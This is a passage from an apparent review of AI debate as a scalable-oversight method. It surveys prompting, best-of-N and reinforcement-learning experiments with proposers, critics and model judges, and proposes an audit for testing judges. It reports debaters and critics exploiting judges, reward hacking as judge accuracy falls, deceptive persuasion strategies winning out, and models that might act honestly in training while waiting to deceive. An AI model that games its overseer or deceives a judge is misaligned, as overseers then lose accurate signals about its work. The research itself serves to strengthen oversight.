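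If judges copy the critic, the critic's advantage over the judge could explain the results by itself, since copying raises the judge's score when the critic is better and changes little otherwise. The judge's written working doesn't rule this out, because a judge can work through a problem and still defer to the critic. None of the five pairings combined a strong critic with a judge who doesn't check, which would be the decisive test. Because there were so few pairings, Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. They also note that the successful pairings were the most capable ones, so something else that capable models share could be the cause.

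Copying would be dangerous if the critic were dishonest, though harmless otherwise. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic free to agree with the proposer isn't an opponent, and that the set-up amounts to a grader with scaffolding. The researchers agreed that the format is not adversarial. The experiment therefore supports using a good critic to produce better labels, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a critic tries to mislead the judge.

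The same commenter suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, since judges score higher on it when they say "correct" and "incorrect" about equally often. The reply reported balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones. Guessing scores 50% on it, however often the guesser says "correct". In the three successful pairings from the May paper, debate raised balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 percentage points and plain accuracy by 8 to 11, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the effect.

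The choice of judge matters more. For the larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with the model that played the critic, and tested the old and new judges with two prompts. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. The simpler prompt omitted these instructions.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
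|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Smaller judge, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Larger judge, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Larger judge, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (*p* = 0.12) |

Debate scored about the same every time, while consultancy improved until the gap almost closed. Half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the smaller judge too suspicious when it was given only one side. The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, however, partly because that judge produced more verdicts that the program couldn't read.

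An earlier study is another reason for caution. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate gave no meaningful improvement over consultancy. They then dropped several problem sets with unreliable answer keys and a format in which two proposers had little reason to engage with each other. Both changes were sensible, but the later success came after a search for conditions in which debate works. Another team should repeat the experiment with new models and problems.

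### An audit that needs only text

Since debate helps some pairs of models and not others, anyone planning to use it should test their own pair first. Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing the critic with the judge on the intended task. Their measurements suggest the following audit, which needs no token probabilities or access to weights:

1. Collect questions with known answers that are as close as possible to the real task.
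2. Have the proposer answer each question, and ask the judge to label each answer correct or incorrect without any arguments.
3. Ask the critic to agree or disagree with each answer and give its reasons.
4. Calculate macro-F1 for the judge's labels and for the critic's. If the critic is not clearly better, debate is unlikely to help.
5. In a fresh request, show the judge each answer with the critique and ask for a new verdict. Compare its macro-F1 with the score from step 2.
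6. Read a sample of verdicts, including wrong ones, and count how often the judge tests the critic's objection instead of repeating it.
7. Instruct the critic to attack right answers and defend wrong ones, and see how often the judge goes along with it.

The last step goes beyond what Elasky and colleagues did. Only this step tests whether the judge can resist a dishonest critic, and a judge that passes the first six steps by copying would fail it.

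For 300 questions, the first six steps take 1,200 requests, and the false critiques and the verdicts on them take another 600. With more questions, the audit can detect smaller effects. With 976 programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues could reliably detect gains of about three to five points. With 120 puzzles, the Gemini pair gained 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 23 points. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 12 points.

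The critic should ideally come from a different developer than the judge. All the judge-critic pairs in these experiments came from one family of models, and related models may make the same mistakes. If they do, the critic will approve the wrong answers that the judge would have missed. Elasky and colleagues planned to test pairs from different families after a reader raised this problem.

Any change to the judge or critic also requires repeating the audit. A better judge can make the critic unnecessary, as the larger Qwen judge nearly did. Debate can also become worthwhile for a pair that failed before if the critic improves.

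### Larger gaps in ability

People will eventually have to judge models that are much more capable than they are, so it matters how results change as the gap in ability between judge and debater grows, as well as what they are for any one pair. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how success at debate and three other oversight games depends on the abilities of the two sides. It used Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. Each model had a general rating, based on users' votes between chatbots' replies, and separate ratings for its skill as a judge and as a debater.

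In debates about common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but as debaters they were no harder to judge. Two of the three other sets of questions showed the same pattern, and on the third neither skill changed much with general rating. Engels and colleagues found this promising because it suggests that improving the judge can improve oversight without stronger debaters cancelling the benefit.

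The result for debaters is flat partly because the same model plays both sides. A stronger model improves both the honest and the dishonest arguments, and the two improvements can cancel out. The better judges may also have known more of the answers before the debate began, as several model judges did in the experiment by Carro and colleagues.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the supervised model were 400 general points above the supervisor. They estimated 51.7% for debate and 13.5% for the next best game. Random play almost never wins the other games, but a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, so the debate estimate is hardly better than chance.

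Debate can still help when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. Gemini 3 Flash solved 13% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles alone, against 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but debate helped it a great deal. This is likely because a critic can point to a square in an example grid that contradicts the proposed rule, and the judge can look at it. When the dispute is about a fact, the judge has nothing similar to inspect.

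The size of the capability gap between judge and debaters seems to matter less than whether the judge can follow the decisive objection. Debates did not help Gemma 7B in 2024 or Qwen3-4B in 2026, while judges as strong as the debaters had little room to improve. Debate worked best between these extremes, when the critic could find flaws that the judge had missed but could recognise.

### Tasks without clear answers

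Researchers hope debate will help with work that no program can grade, such as research plans and contracts. Elasky and colleagues chose programs and puzzles because they could check the verdicts, and they say it is an open question whether the results carry over to such work. They had difficulties with answer keys even on these tasks, which shows what could go wrong when verdicts are harder to check.

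The researchers had first used BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks. With debate, judges approved 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to the benchmark. A review by several models found problems in 57% of the tasks, most often instructions with more than one reasonable meaning. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates, but the tests required nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge agreed, so the tests marked all of them wrong.

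Contracts and research plans contain many ambiguities, and they have no test suite that could resolve them, even imperfectly. A debater can defend whichever reading favors its side, so the judge has to decide what the question means before deciding which debater is right.

In one mathematics trial, the proposer reached the right number, and the critic accepted the most important step without proof and approved the answer. This would count as a success in an experiment that grades only final answers. But the judge of a research plan mostly has to assess the reasoning, so a critic that checks conclusions and skims the argument would be of little use.

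The debate format may also matter more for such tasks. Most experiments with model judges use free-form debate, in which the debaters write what they like within a word limit and don't have to narrow the dispute to one claim. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov et al., 2026) studies this format specifically. The proofs rely on stricter rules, so a more structured version might still succeed even if free-form debate fails on open-ended work.

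The audit can be adapted to a task without an answer key if experts supply the answers for a small sample. For the supply contract, lawyers could take 150 sound clauses, write a flawed version of each, and record what is wrong with it. The critic would have to both reject the clause and find the recorded flaw, so it couldn't score well by luck or for a bad reason. A critic that couldn't find even the planted flaws would not be worth showing to a judge. A good score would be encouraging but not conclusive, because real flaws may be subtler than the ones lawyers plant.

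## Experiments that select the strongest of many sampled arguments

Best-of-N is the closest thing to training that text-only access allows. A debater writes N arguments, a judge scores each, and the program submits the highest-scoring one. This leaves the model's weights unchanged but keeps its weak arguments from reaching the final judge, much as training would make them rarer.

### How selection imitates training

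Suppose a model has written four answers and a judge has ranked them. Best-of-2 means drawing two of the four at random, possibly the same one twice, and keeping the better. The top answer is kept unless both draws miss it, which has probability (3/4)² = 9/16, so it has a 7/16 chance of being kept. The other three have chances of 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, in order of rank. With a single random draw, each answer would have a 4/16 chance.

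The same reasoning works for any numbers. Rank the *N* answers from 1 (worst) to *N* (best) and draw *n* of them. The winner has rank *r* or lower only if every draw does, which has probability (*r*/*N*)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that the winner ranks below *r* leaves:

P(rank *r* wins) = (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r*−1)/*N*)ⁿ

With a pool of 50 answers and *n* = 10, the best answer has an 18% chance of being selected, and there is an 89% chance that the selected answer is one of the ten best. A researcher can pay for one large pool and then calculate the effect of more or less selection by changing *n*, without querying the model again.

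### Selecting on both sides

In a trained debate, the critic would improve along with the proposer. Arcadia Alignment imitated this with a nested form of best-of-N. For each proposal, the program finds the critique that weakens it most, then chooses the proposal that holds up best against its critique.

Suppose a model has written three proposals about the supply contract and three critiques of each. The table shows invented values for the judge's probability that each proposal is right.

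| Proposal | No critique | With each critique | Average critique | Best-of-2 critic | Most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The price can't rise for a year | 0.95 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| B. Only a fuel surcharge can raise it | 0.75 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| C. The supplier can raise it at will | 0.50 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

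If B is right, a judge who reads only the proposals will wrongly prefer A. Two of the critiques of A are vague, but the third quotes the surcharge clause and lowers the judge's probability that A is right to 0.20. A critic that picked critiques at random would still leave A ahead on average. A best-of-2 critic submits the most damaging critique 5/9 of the time, which is enough to put B ahead.

The proposer then selects among the proposals using these scores. With best-of-10, B's chance of selection is 2% if the judge sees no critiques, because B ranks second, and 98% with the best-of-2 critic, because B ranks first. Strong selection increases both the benefit of a good scoring system and the harm from a bad one.

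### Persuasive debaters in 2024

Khan and colleagues used selection to test how increasingly persuasive debaters affect a judge. In each round, a debater wrote up to 32 arguments. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, evaluated each one alongside a dummy reply in which the opponent only insisted it was right. The debater submitted the argument for which GPT-4-Turbo gave its side the highest probability. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models by varying the amount of selection and revision, then rated them in a tournament.

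Judges were more accurate when the debaters were better at winning. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest start out bad at defending wrong answers, so selection can improve their deceptive arguments more than their honest ones. In a debate, selection also improves the opponent's arguments.

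The consultancy result may reflect the judge as much as the method. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which would lead to poor results for any consultancy.

The experiment also showed that the same model should score the arguments and judge the debates. When GPT-4-Base selected the arguments and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, accuracy was lower than when GPT-4-Turbo did both. This is a problem for researchers who want to use a closed model as the judge and an open model's token probabilities to select arguments, because the open model may choose arguments that persuade it but not the judge.

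Khan and colleagues found that sampling more than 16 arguments didn't help further. This may not be a real limit, because they used a higher temperature when sampling 32, which may have made the arguments worse.

### Does a critic protect the judge?

Khan and colleagues measured how often the judge chose the correct answer out of two. Arcadia Alignment's 2026 experiments measured how often the proposer's selected answer was correct. The second measure is closer to the purpose of training, because users of a trained model would get its answer without a debate. A judge that makes many mistakes can still be useful for selecting correct answers, as long as it usually scores them above wrong ones.

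Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters in the main experiments, and three weaker open-weight models served as judges. The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F that the proposer had to prove in Lean. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. The critic had to attack every solution and the proposer had to defend it, and neither could concede.

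Selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone was risky. On the programming problems, stronger selection made the judge approve the chosen solution more often, but that solution was correct less often. Some wrong solutions looked better to the judge than the right ones, and stronger selection chose them more often. This is judge exploitation, even though no model was trying to fool the judge. On the puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

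Adding a critic helped. On the programming problems and Lean proofs, the judge approved fewer solutions, and the selected ones were right more often. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles. On the Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy and made the judge much more willing to approve solutions.

Rebuttals may have mattered less in Elasky and colleagues' experiments than in Arcadia Alignment's because Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct solution. Arcadia Alignment's critic had to invent flaws in it, which gave the proposer something to rebut.

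A longer debate uses more computation, so Arcadia Alignment compared it with giving the proposer as many extra tokens to think with as the debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs, which a computer can check anyway.

### Why a stronger critic added nothing measurable

Selecting the most damaging critiques did not measurably change accuracy in any of the three domains, or in a second test with 30 randomly chosen questions. This is surprising because the contest between two improving debaters is central to the 2018 proposal.

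This is partly because the "unoptimised" critic was already quite strong. Its score for each solution was an average over 50 critiques, so a flaw that only some of them mentioned still lowered the score. A follow-up analysis in a comment on the post found that averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while choosing the harshest one helped very little, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. In the contract example, the average favoured the wrong proposal because only one critique in three found the flaw. If two in three had found it, the average would have favoured the right proposal.

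The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because it used only 28 questions and strong selection adds noise by making the result depend on a few extreme critiques. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic did help, usually because it worked out a numerical example on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best critic couldn't find a working counterexample, and selecting for harsh critiques made results worse.

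One of Arcadia Alignment's examples of a successful critique is less reassuring than it looks, because the critique rejected a wrong formula on the basis of a wrong calculation. The problem asks how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer's program used a guessed formula that gives 6 for two arms of length 1. The right answer is 5, because the first step reaches one tip and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. The weaker critique also calculated 6, concluded that the formula worked in this case, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. The stronger critique miscalculated the answer as 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

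Both critiques got the sum wrong. The second worked better because its wrong sum happened to differ from the formula's result. Selection favors critiques that look like counterexamples, whether or not their calculations are right, so it could also make a correct program look wrong.

### What token probabilities were for

Arcadia Alignment's debaters needed only text access, but its judge also had to return token probabilities. The judge answered "yes" or "no", and the score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both words.

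In an example from Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo gave the debater's side a probability of 99.98% with one argument and 95.3% with another. Eight text verdicts would usually leave the two arguments tied, because the second would still win all eight about 68% of the time. But token probabilities are not always trustworthy. GPT-4-Turbo was still more than 98% confident in a quarter of the cases where it reversed its verdict after the two answers swapped places.

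For each question, Arcadia Alignment generated 50,000 debates using about 52,500 calls to the debater model, which cost about $500. The open-weight judge cost about $3. Sampling eight text verdicts per debate, instead of reading the judge's token probabilities, would take 400,000 judge calls per question. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, those calls would cost about $160, and a hundred verdicts per debate would cost about $2,000.

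On the programming problems, Arcadia Alignment let one judge reason before answering and replaced its token probabilities with the share of eight verdicts. The conclusions about the critic and rebuttal hardly changed, so eight verdicts may be enough. Ties matter less in this set-up because each solution's score is an average over many debates, which makes the score fairly fine-grained even when the verdicts are coarse.

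The results also suggest a much cheaper design. If averaging a few critiques works as well as finding the harshest one, a researcher could sample 50 solutions with five critiques each and skip the rebuttals. That would take 300 debater calls and cost about $3 at the same price per call. Judging each critique eight times would take 2,000 judge calls and give each solution a score out of 40. Nobody has tested this version, which would work better on tasks where most critiques find the flaw than on tasks where few do.

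Asking the judge for a score takes even less compute, but the scores are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Choosing the top-scoring answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have.

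Asking the judge which of two answers is better worked much more often. On 7,000 pairs, it reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement that was achieved from 21% to 61%. The gain was less consistent when the judge had to choose among four answers with a limited number of calls. The experiment used ordinary answers, not debates, but the method needs only text, and a knockout tournament among 50 arguments takes 49 comparisons. A knockout finds only one winner, though, and calculating the effect of different amounts of selection, as Arcadia Alignment did, requires a full ranking.

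### Improving the prompt instead

Best-of-N repeats its sampling and selection for every question. Prompt optimisation changes the debater's instructions, so an improvement carries over to later questions. The program tries several prompts, keeps the ones that win the most debates, has a model write variations on them, and repeats.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) started with 35 short prompts in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. They tested the prompts against each other in debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. After each tournament, the program dropped the weaker half of each family and a model wrote replacements based on the ones that remained. After 20 generations, the prompts had an average Elo rating of 544, compared with 412 for prompts that a model had written without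 this feedback.

Prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89 between rating and accuracy in one run. That run used the smallest model and only ten questions, and it included a family of prompts that the researchers had bred to argue badly. Including them would strengthen the correlation even if persuasiveness made little difference to accuracy among the good debaters.

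In another run, logical strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two, a change that a shorter run would have missed. Reedi and colleagues accept that persuasion should not be the only goal, because it can reward deception.

This study also used the judge's token probabilities to decide matches. They were convenient but not essential, since a program could instead count wins over more debates. Coarse verdicts are less of a problem for prompt optimisation than for best-of-N, because prompt optimisation compares a few dozen prompts over many questions rather than thousands of arguments about one.

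An optimised prompt can make a model use the same trick across questions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt edit that raised the share of a model's explanations accepted by a judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit added the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make the model more precise at identifying defects. A person can spot an instruction like this by reading the prompt, which is much harder with a change to a model's weights.

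Debaters can also learn from examples in their prompts (in-context learning). Khan and colleagues gave Claude 2.1 transcripts of earlier debates with the winner marked. Compared with no transcripts, eight made it debate slightly better and 32 made it debate worse. Best-of-8 sampling worked far better than either. Newer models handle long prompts better, so this result may be out of date.

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had the judge state its probabilities after every round so that the debaters could adapt. Their theory predicts that some randomness helps players in such games, so they added noise to the probabilities that each debater saw and made the debaters' replies more varied. On 100 questions, the judge gave the right answer more often with both changes than with neither (*p* = 0.045 on a one-sided test). This is weak evidence,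 because they tested three variations and used GPT-3.5.

### Behaviour the model almost never produces

Best-of-*n* can only select arguments that the model has written. If a model uses a deceptive tactic once in a million arguments, a pool of 50 arguments has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing it. Even if the judge always picks the tactic when it appears, best-of-*n* makes it at most *n* times as likely.

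A similar limit applies to the model's behaviour as a whole. Wahi cites a proof that best-of-*n* can shift a model's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log *n* − (*n*−1)/*n*. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The limit is 1.4 for *n* = 10 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000, so taking a hundred times as many samples raises it only about fourfold.

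Training has no such ceiling, because each update starts from the model the last one produced. Six rounds that each made a tactic ten times as likely could turn a one-in-a-million event into usual behavior. Training can also reach the tactic gradually, as when a slightly evasive argument wins and becomes common, and then more evasive versions of it appear.

Prompts can elicit behaviours that sampling is unlikely to find. An instruction such as "You lie", one of the starting prompts in the study by Reedi and colleagues, can immediately make a rare behaviour common. But the search will miss the behaviour if no person or model thinks of the instruction, and examples in a prompt have the same limitation.

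Best-of-N also selects separately for each question, so it cannot learn a trick that fools the judge on all of them. Arcadia Alignment lists this as one of the main differences from training. It still expects the early trend to carry over, because Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between a judge's approval and real accuracy under best-of-N and reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning went further along the curve. Their experiments had no opponent, and Arcadia Alignment cautions that the comparison is less straightforward with two players. If accuracy falls while approval rises under best-of-10, there is good reason to expect trouble in training, but even if accuracy is still rising, training could push the model past the point where it starts to fall.

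## Experiments that train debaters with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a debater's weights change after every batch of debates, so an argument that wins on one question affects how the model argues on later ones. Researchers can therefore test the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that debaters who learn from losing will learn to be honest. These experiments require more than text access to the models being trained, but text access is enough for any other models involved.

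### What can stay a black box

In a basic version of the method, a model writes a response *y* to a prompt *x*, and the judge's verdict becomes a reward *r*. The program then moves the model's weights θ in the direction

(*r* − *b*) ∇θ log πθ(*y* | *x*)

Here πθ(*y* | *x*) is the model's probability of giving its response *y* to the prompt *x*, and *b* is usually the average reward for several responses to the same prompt. Training then makes responses that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

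Calculating the gradient ∇θ requires the debater's weights. The judge affects the formula only through the number *r*, so it can be a person or a closed model that returns just a verdict. Any debater that the researcher isn't training can also be closed. For example, a commercial model could write critiques while an open-weight proposer learns to withstand them.

Text verdicts work as rewards as long as they differ between responses to the same prompt. If every response gets the same score, *r* − *b* is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Asking for several verdicts on each response makes such ties rarer, and this is affordable on a small scale. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on 64 responses per step for at least 150 steps. For 150 steps, eight verdicts on each of the 9,600 responses would take 76,800 requests and cost about $31 at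 GPT-6 Luna's prices.

### Early results

Anthropic's 2023 training runs did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to succeed, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn, the program sampled two speeches, played out the debate from each, and made the more successful speech more likely. This was a variant of direct preference optimisation, which is simpler to run than full reinforcement learning. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the starting models (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Training a consultant in the same way produced no gain.

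After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while consultants mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' win rates with the judge used in training had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with a second judge that had played no part in training. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what persuaded one particular judge.

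There was little sign that the debaters' rebuttals mattered. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. Arnesen and colleagues also needed more than text access to the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. They fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service and read its token probabilities, because the probabilities it stated in text were overconfident.

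Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) moved to tasks where the judge sees everything and the proposer chooses its own answer. They trained a Qwen3-30B model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Training with a critic made the proposer more accurate than training without one, but less accurate than training on the true answers. The judge rejected more and more correct answers because the critic had learned to call every solution wrong.

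Training can favour right answers even when most of the judge's verdicts are wrong, because the proposer learns from differences between rewards. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 90% of right answers and 99% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, only 28% of the verdicts are correct. But a right answer still gets an average reward of 0.10, compared with 0.01 for a wrong one, so training favours right answers. It would stop doing so if the critic became persuasive enough to make the judge reject every answer.

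The accuracy gain is hard to interpret because it comes from a single random seed and, as Kenton and colleagues note, the model could already solve most of the problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which left room for improvement that it would not have had without the limit.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

The August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The same model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played every debater. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which the debaters did not train on. At the start of training, the debater model solved slightly fewer, but it soon overtook the judge.

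The judge read a solution and one critique, then decided whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward was *r*, the share of the eight verdicts that were in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. For comparison, the team trained the model without a critic, and with a program that checked its answers against the answer key. In the runs with a judge, they used the key only to measure the results.

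| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the true answers, though the absolute gain was only about two points. The team put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same question as independent. They compared four runs with debate, three without a critic and only one with the true answers.

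Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued, even though the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. On a task without an answer key, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked, so it would be hard to use a method that depends on stopping training at that point.

Some of debate's stability may come from slower learning. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A model that learns more slowly should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses.

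### Measuring judge exploitation

The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth. Let *TP* be the number of right answers the judge approves, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it approves and *FN* the right answers it rejects. Then:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

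A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. The table gives an invented example with 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones at both stages.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 630 of 700 | 690 of 700 |
| Wrong answers approved | 90 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.93 |
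| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 75% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The proposer solves no more problems than before, but its reward has gone up. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. Their definition also covers the opposite failure, seen by Wells and colleagues, in which a critic persuades the judge not to approve correct answers.

Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily. The proposer increasingly wrote to influence the judge rather than to solve the problem, and the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the judge kept working through the mathematics.

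Learning to fool the judge may be easier than learning mathematics. When the team trained the model on a fifth of the problems, its mathematical skill carried over less well to new problems, but its ability to win the judge's approval declined much less. The team suggests that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

The team also tried having the judge compare two solutions and pick the better one. In training, the model learned to exploit the judge faster this way than when the judge scored each solution separately, although Landesberg found that pairwise comparison works well for choosing among existing answers. The judge's preferences depended partly on things other than correctness, and the model learned those preferences more efficiently from comparisons.

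### Keeping the critic in check

A critic is a second model with an incentive to mislead the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The team then penalised critiques that were too long, and training stayed stable with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. They think exploitation is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

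The critic has the advantage of seeing the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. A word limit reduces this advantage, but it may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. That drawback could be much more serious for a long contract than for a competition problem.

Telling the critic to be honest did not help. By the end of training, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions behaved the same as one instructed to present the strongest case against every solution, because both earned 1 − *r*. The critic often conceded at first but rarely did later.

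In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the best case for a client, guilty or not. Users of the finished model would see only the proposer's first answer, so the critic's job is to make that answer as good as possible. This is reasonable as long as right answers keep earning more reward than wrong ones. But the proposer and critic share the same weights, so the finished model has also practised misleading a judge. The study did not test whether that affects its honesty elsewhere.

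### Weaker judges and misaligned debaters

To simulate a less capable supervisor, the team turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC held up best when the proposer could answer the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. Accuracy followed the same order. A proposer trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

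This is better evidence for longer debates than the prompting experiments provided, where extra rounds rarely mattered. The rebuttal also made no difference with the normal judge, probably because that judge was already doing well enough without it. The weakened judge accepted many of the critic's false claims, and a rebuttal let the proposer answer them, although the rebuttals were not especially honest either.

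In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give a wrong but convincing answer. Its accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to about the normal peak, both with and without a critic. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to always argue for the wrong verdict. The proposer still became about as accurate as usual, but the critic kept deceiving the judge and the MCC was lower.

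The team calls this a mild test. A model instructed to deceive gains by abandoning the instruction as soon as honesty earns more reward, but a model with its own reasons to deceive might answer honestly during training and wait for a better opportunity.

### How much a better judge would help

A critic can identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training critics on the true answers, using solutions from a fixed model. A critic rewarded for labelling solutions correctly learned to do it reasonably well, but progress was slow when the reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

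Wang's experiments also suggest that the judge's quality matters. Wang trained models (policies) of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, without a critic, and tested 12 combinations of policy and judge. Judges approved more answers during training in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded correct answers rather than answers the judge approved, so it could have learned more from a better reward signal.

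Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end of it (correlation −0.69). Kenton and colleagues wrote that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, which might mean that the gap between them determines how quickly the judge is fooled. But in one comparison that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that a judge's own ability may matter more than its lead, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations. Nearly all of the judges were also at least as large as the policy, so the experiment did not directly test weak judges.

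If the judge's quality is decisive, a researcher training an open-weight model might do better with a strong closed judge that returns only text than with a weak open judge that returns token probabilities. This option is less useful to a developer training the most capable model, because no stronger judge exists.

### Frozen critics and trained critics

Kenton and colleagues needed only text access to the judge, but they apparently needed more than that for the critic. In preliminary experiments, they trained the proposer against frozen critics queried through an API. These runs did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. The team concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential.

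This is the most important result for anyone who can train an open-weight proposer but wants to use a stronger closed model as the critic, yet it is one of the least documented. The paper mentions it in one sentence, along with a failed attempt to allow draws, and doesn't report figures, name the critic models or give their instructions. The result is a reason to expect problems with frozen critics, but it doesn't show that all of them would fail.

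A plausible reason for the failure is that a frozen critic misses the same kinds of error throughout training, so the proposer can learn to make only those errors. A trained critic can respond by looking for them. When Kenton and colleagues paired proposers and critics from different stages of training, the critic became harder to beat over roughly the first quarter of training and then levelled off.

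*RLAC* (2025) uses the same idea for open-ended writing tasks. Its critic produces a requirement that the generator's text probably violates, and the generator learns to satisfy every requirement the critic might produce. Training alternates between the two models, so the checks follow the generator's current weaknesses and nobody has to list every requirement in advance.

Arcadia Alignment's sampling experiments seem to point the other way. A prompted critic improved accuracy on two of three kinds of task, and selecting stronger critiques added nothing measurable. But the two designs differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

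- **Learning across questions.** Best-of-N treats each question separately, so Arcadia Alignment's proposer could not learn which errors the critic usually missed. Training can teach exactly that.
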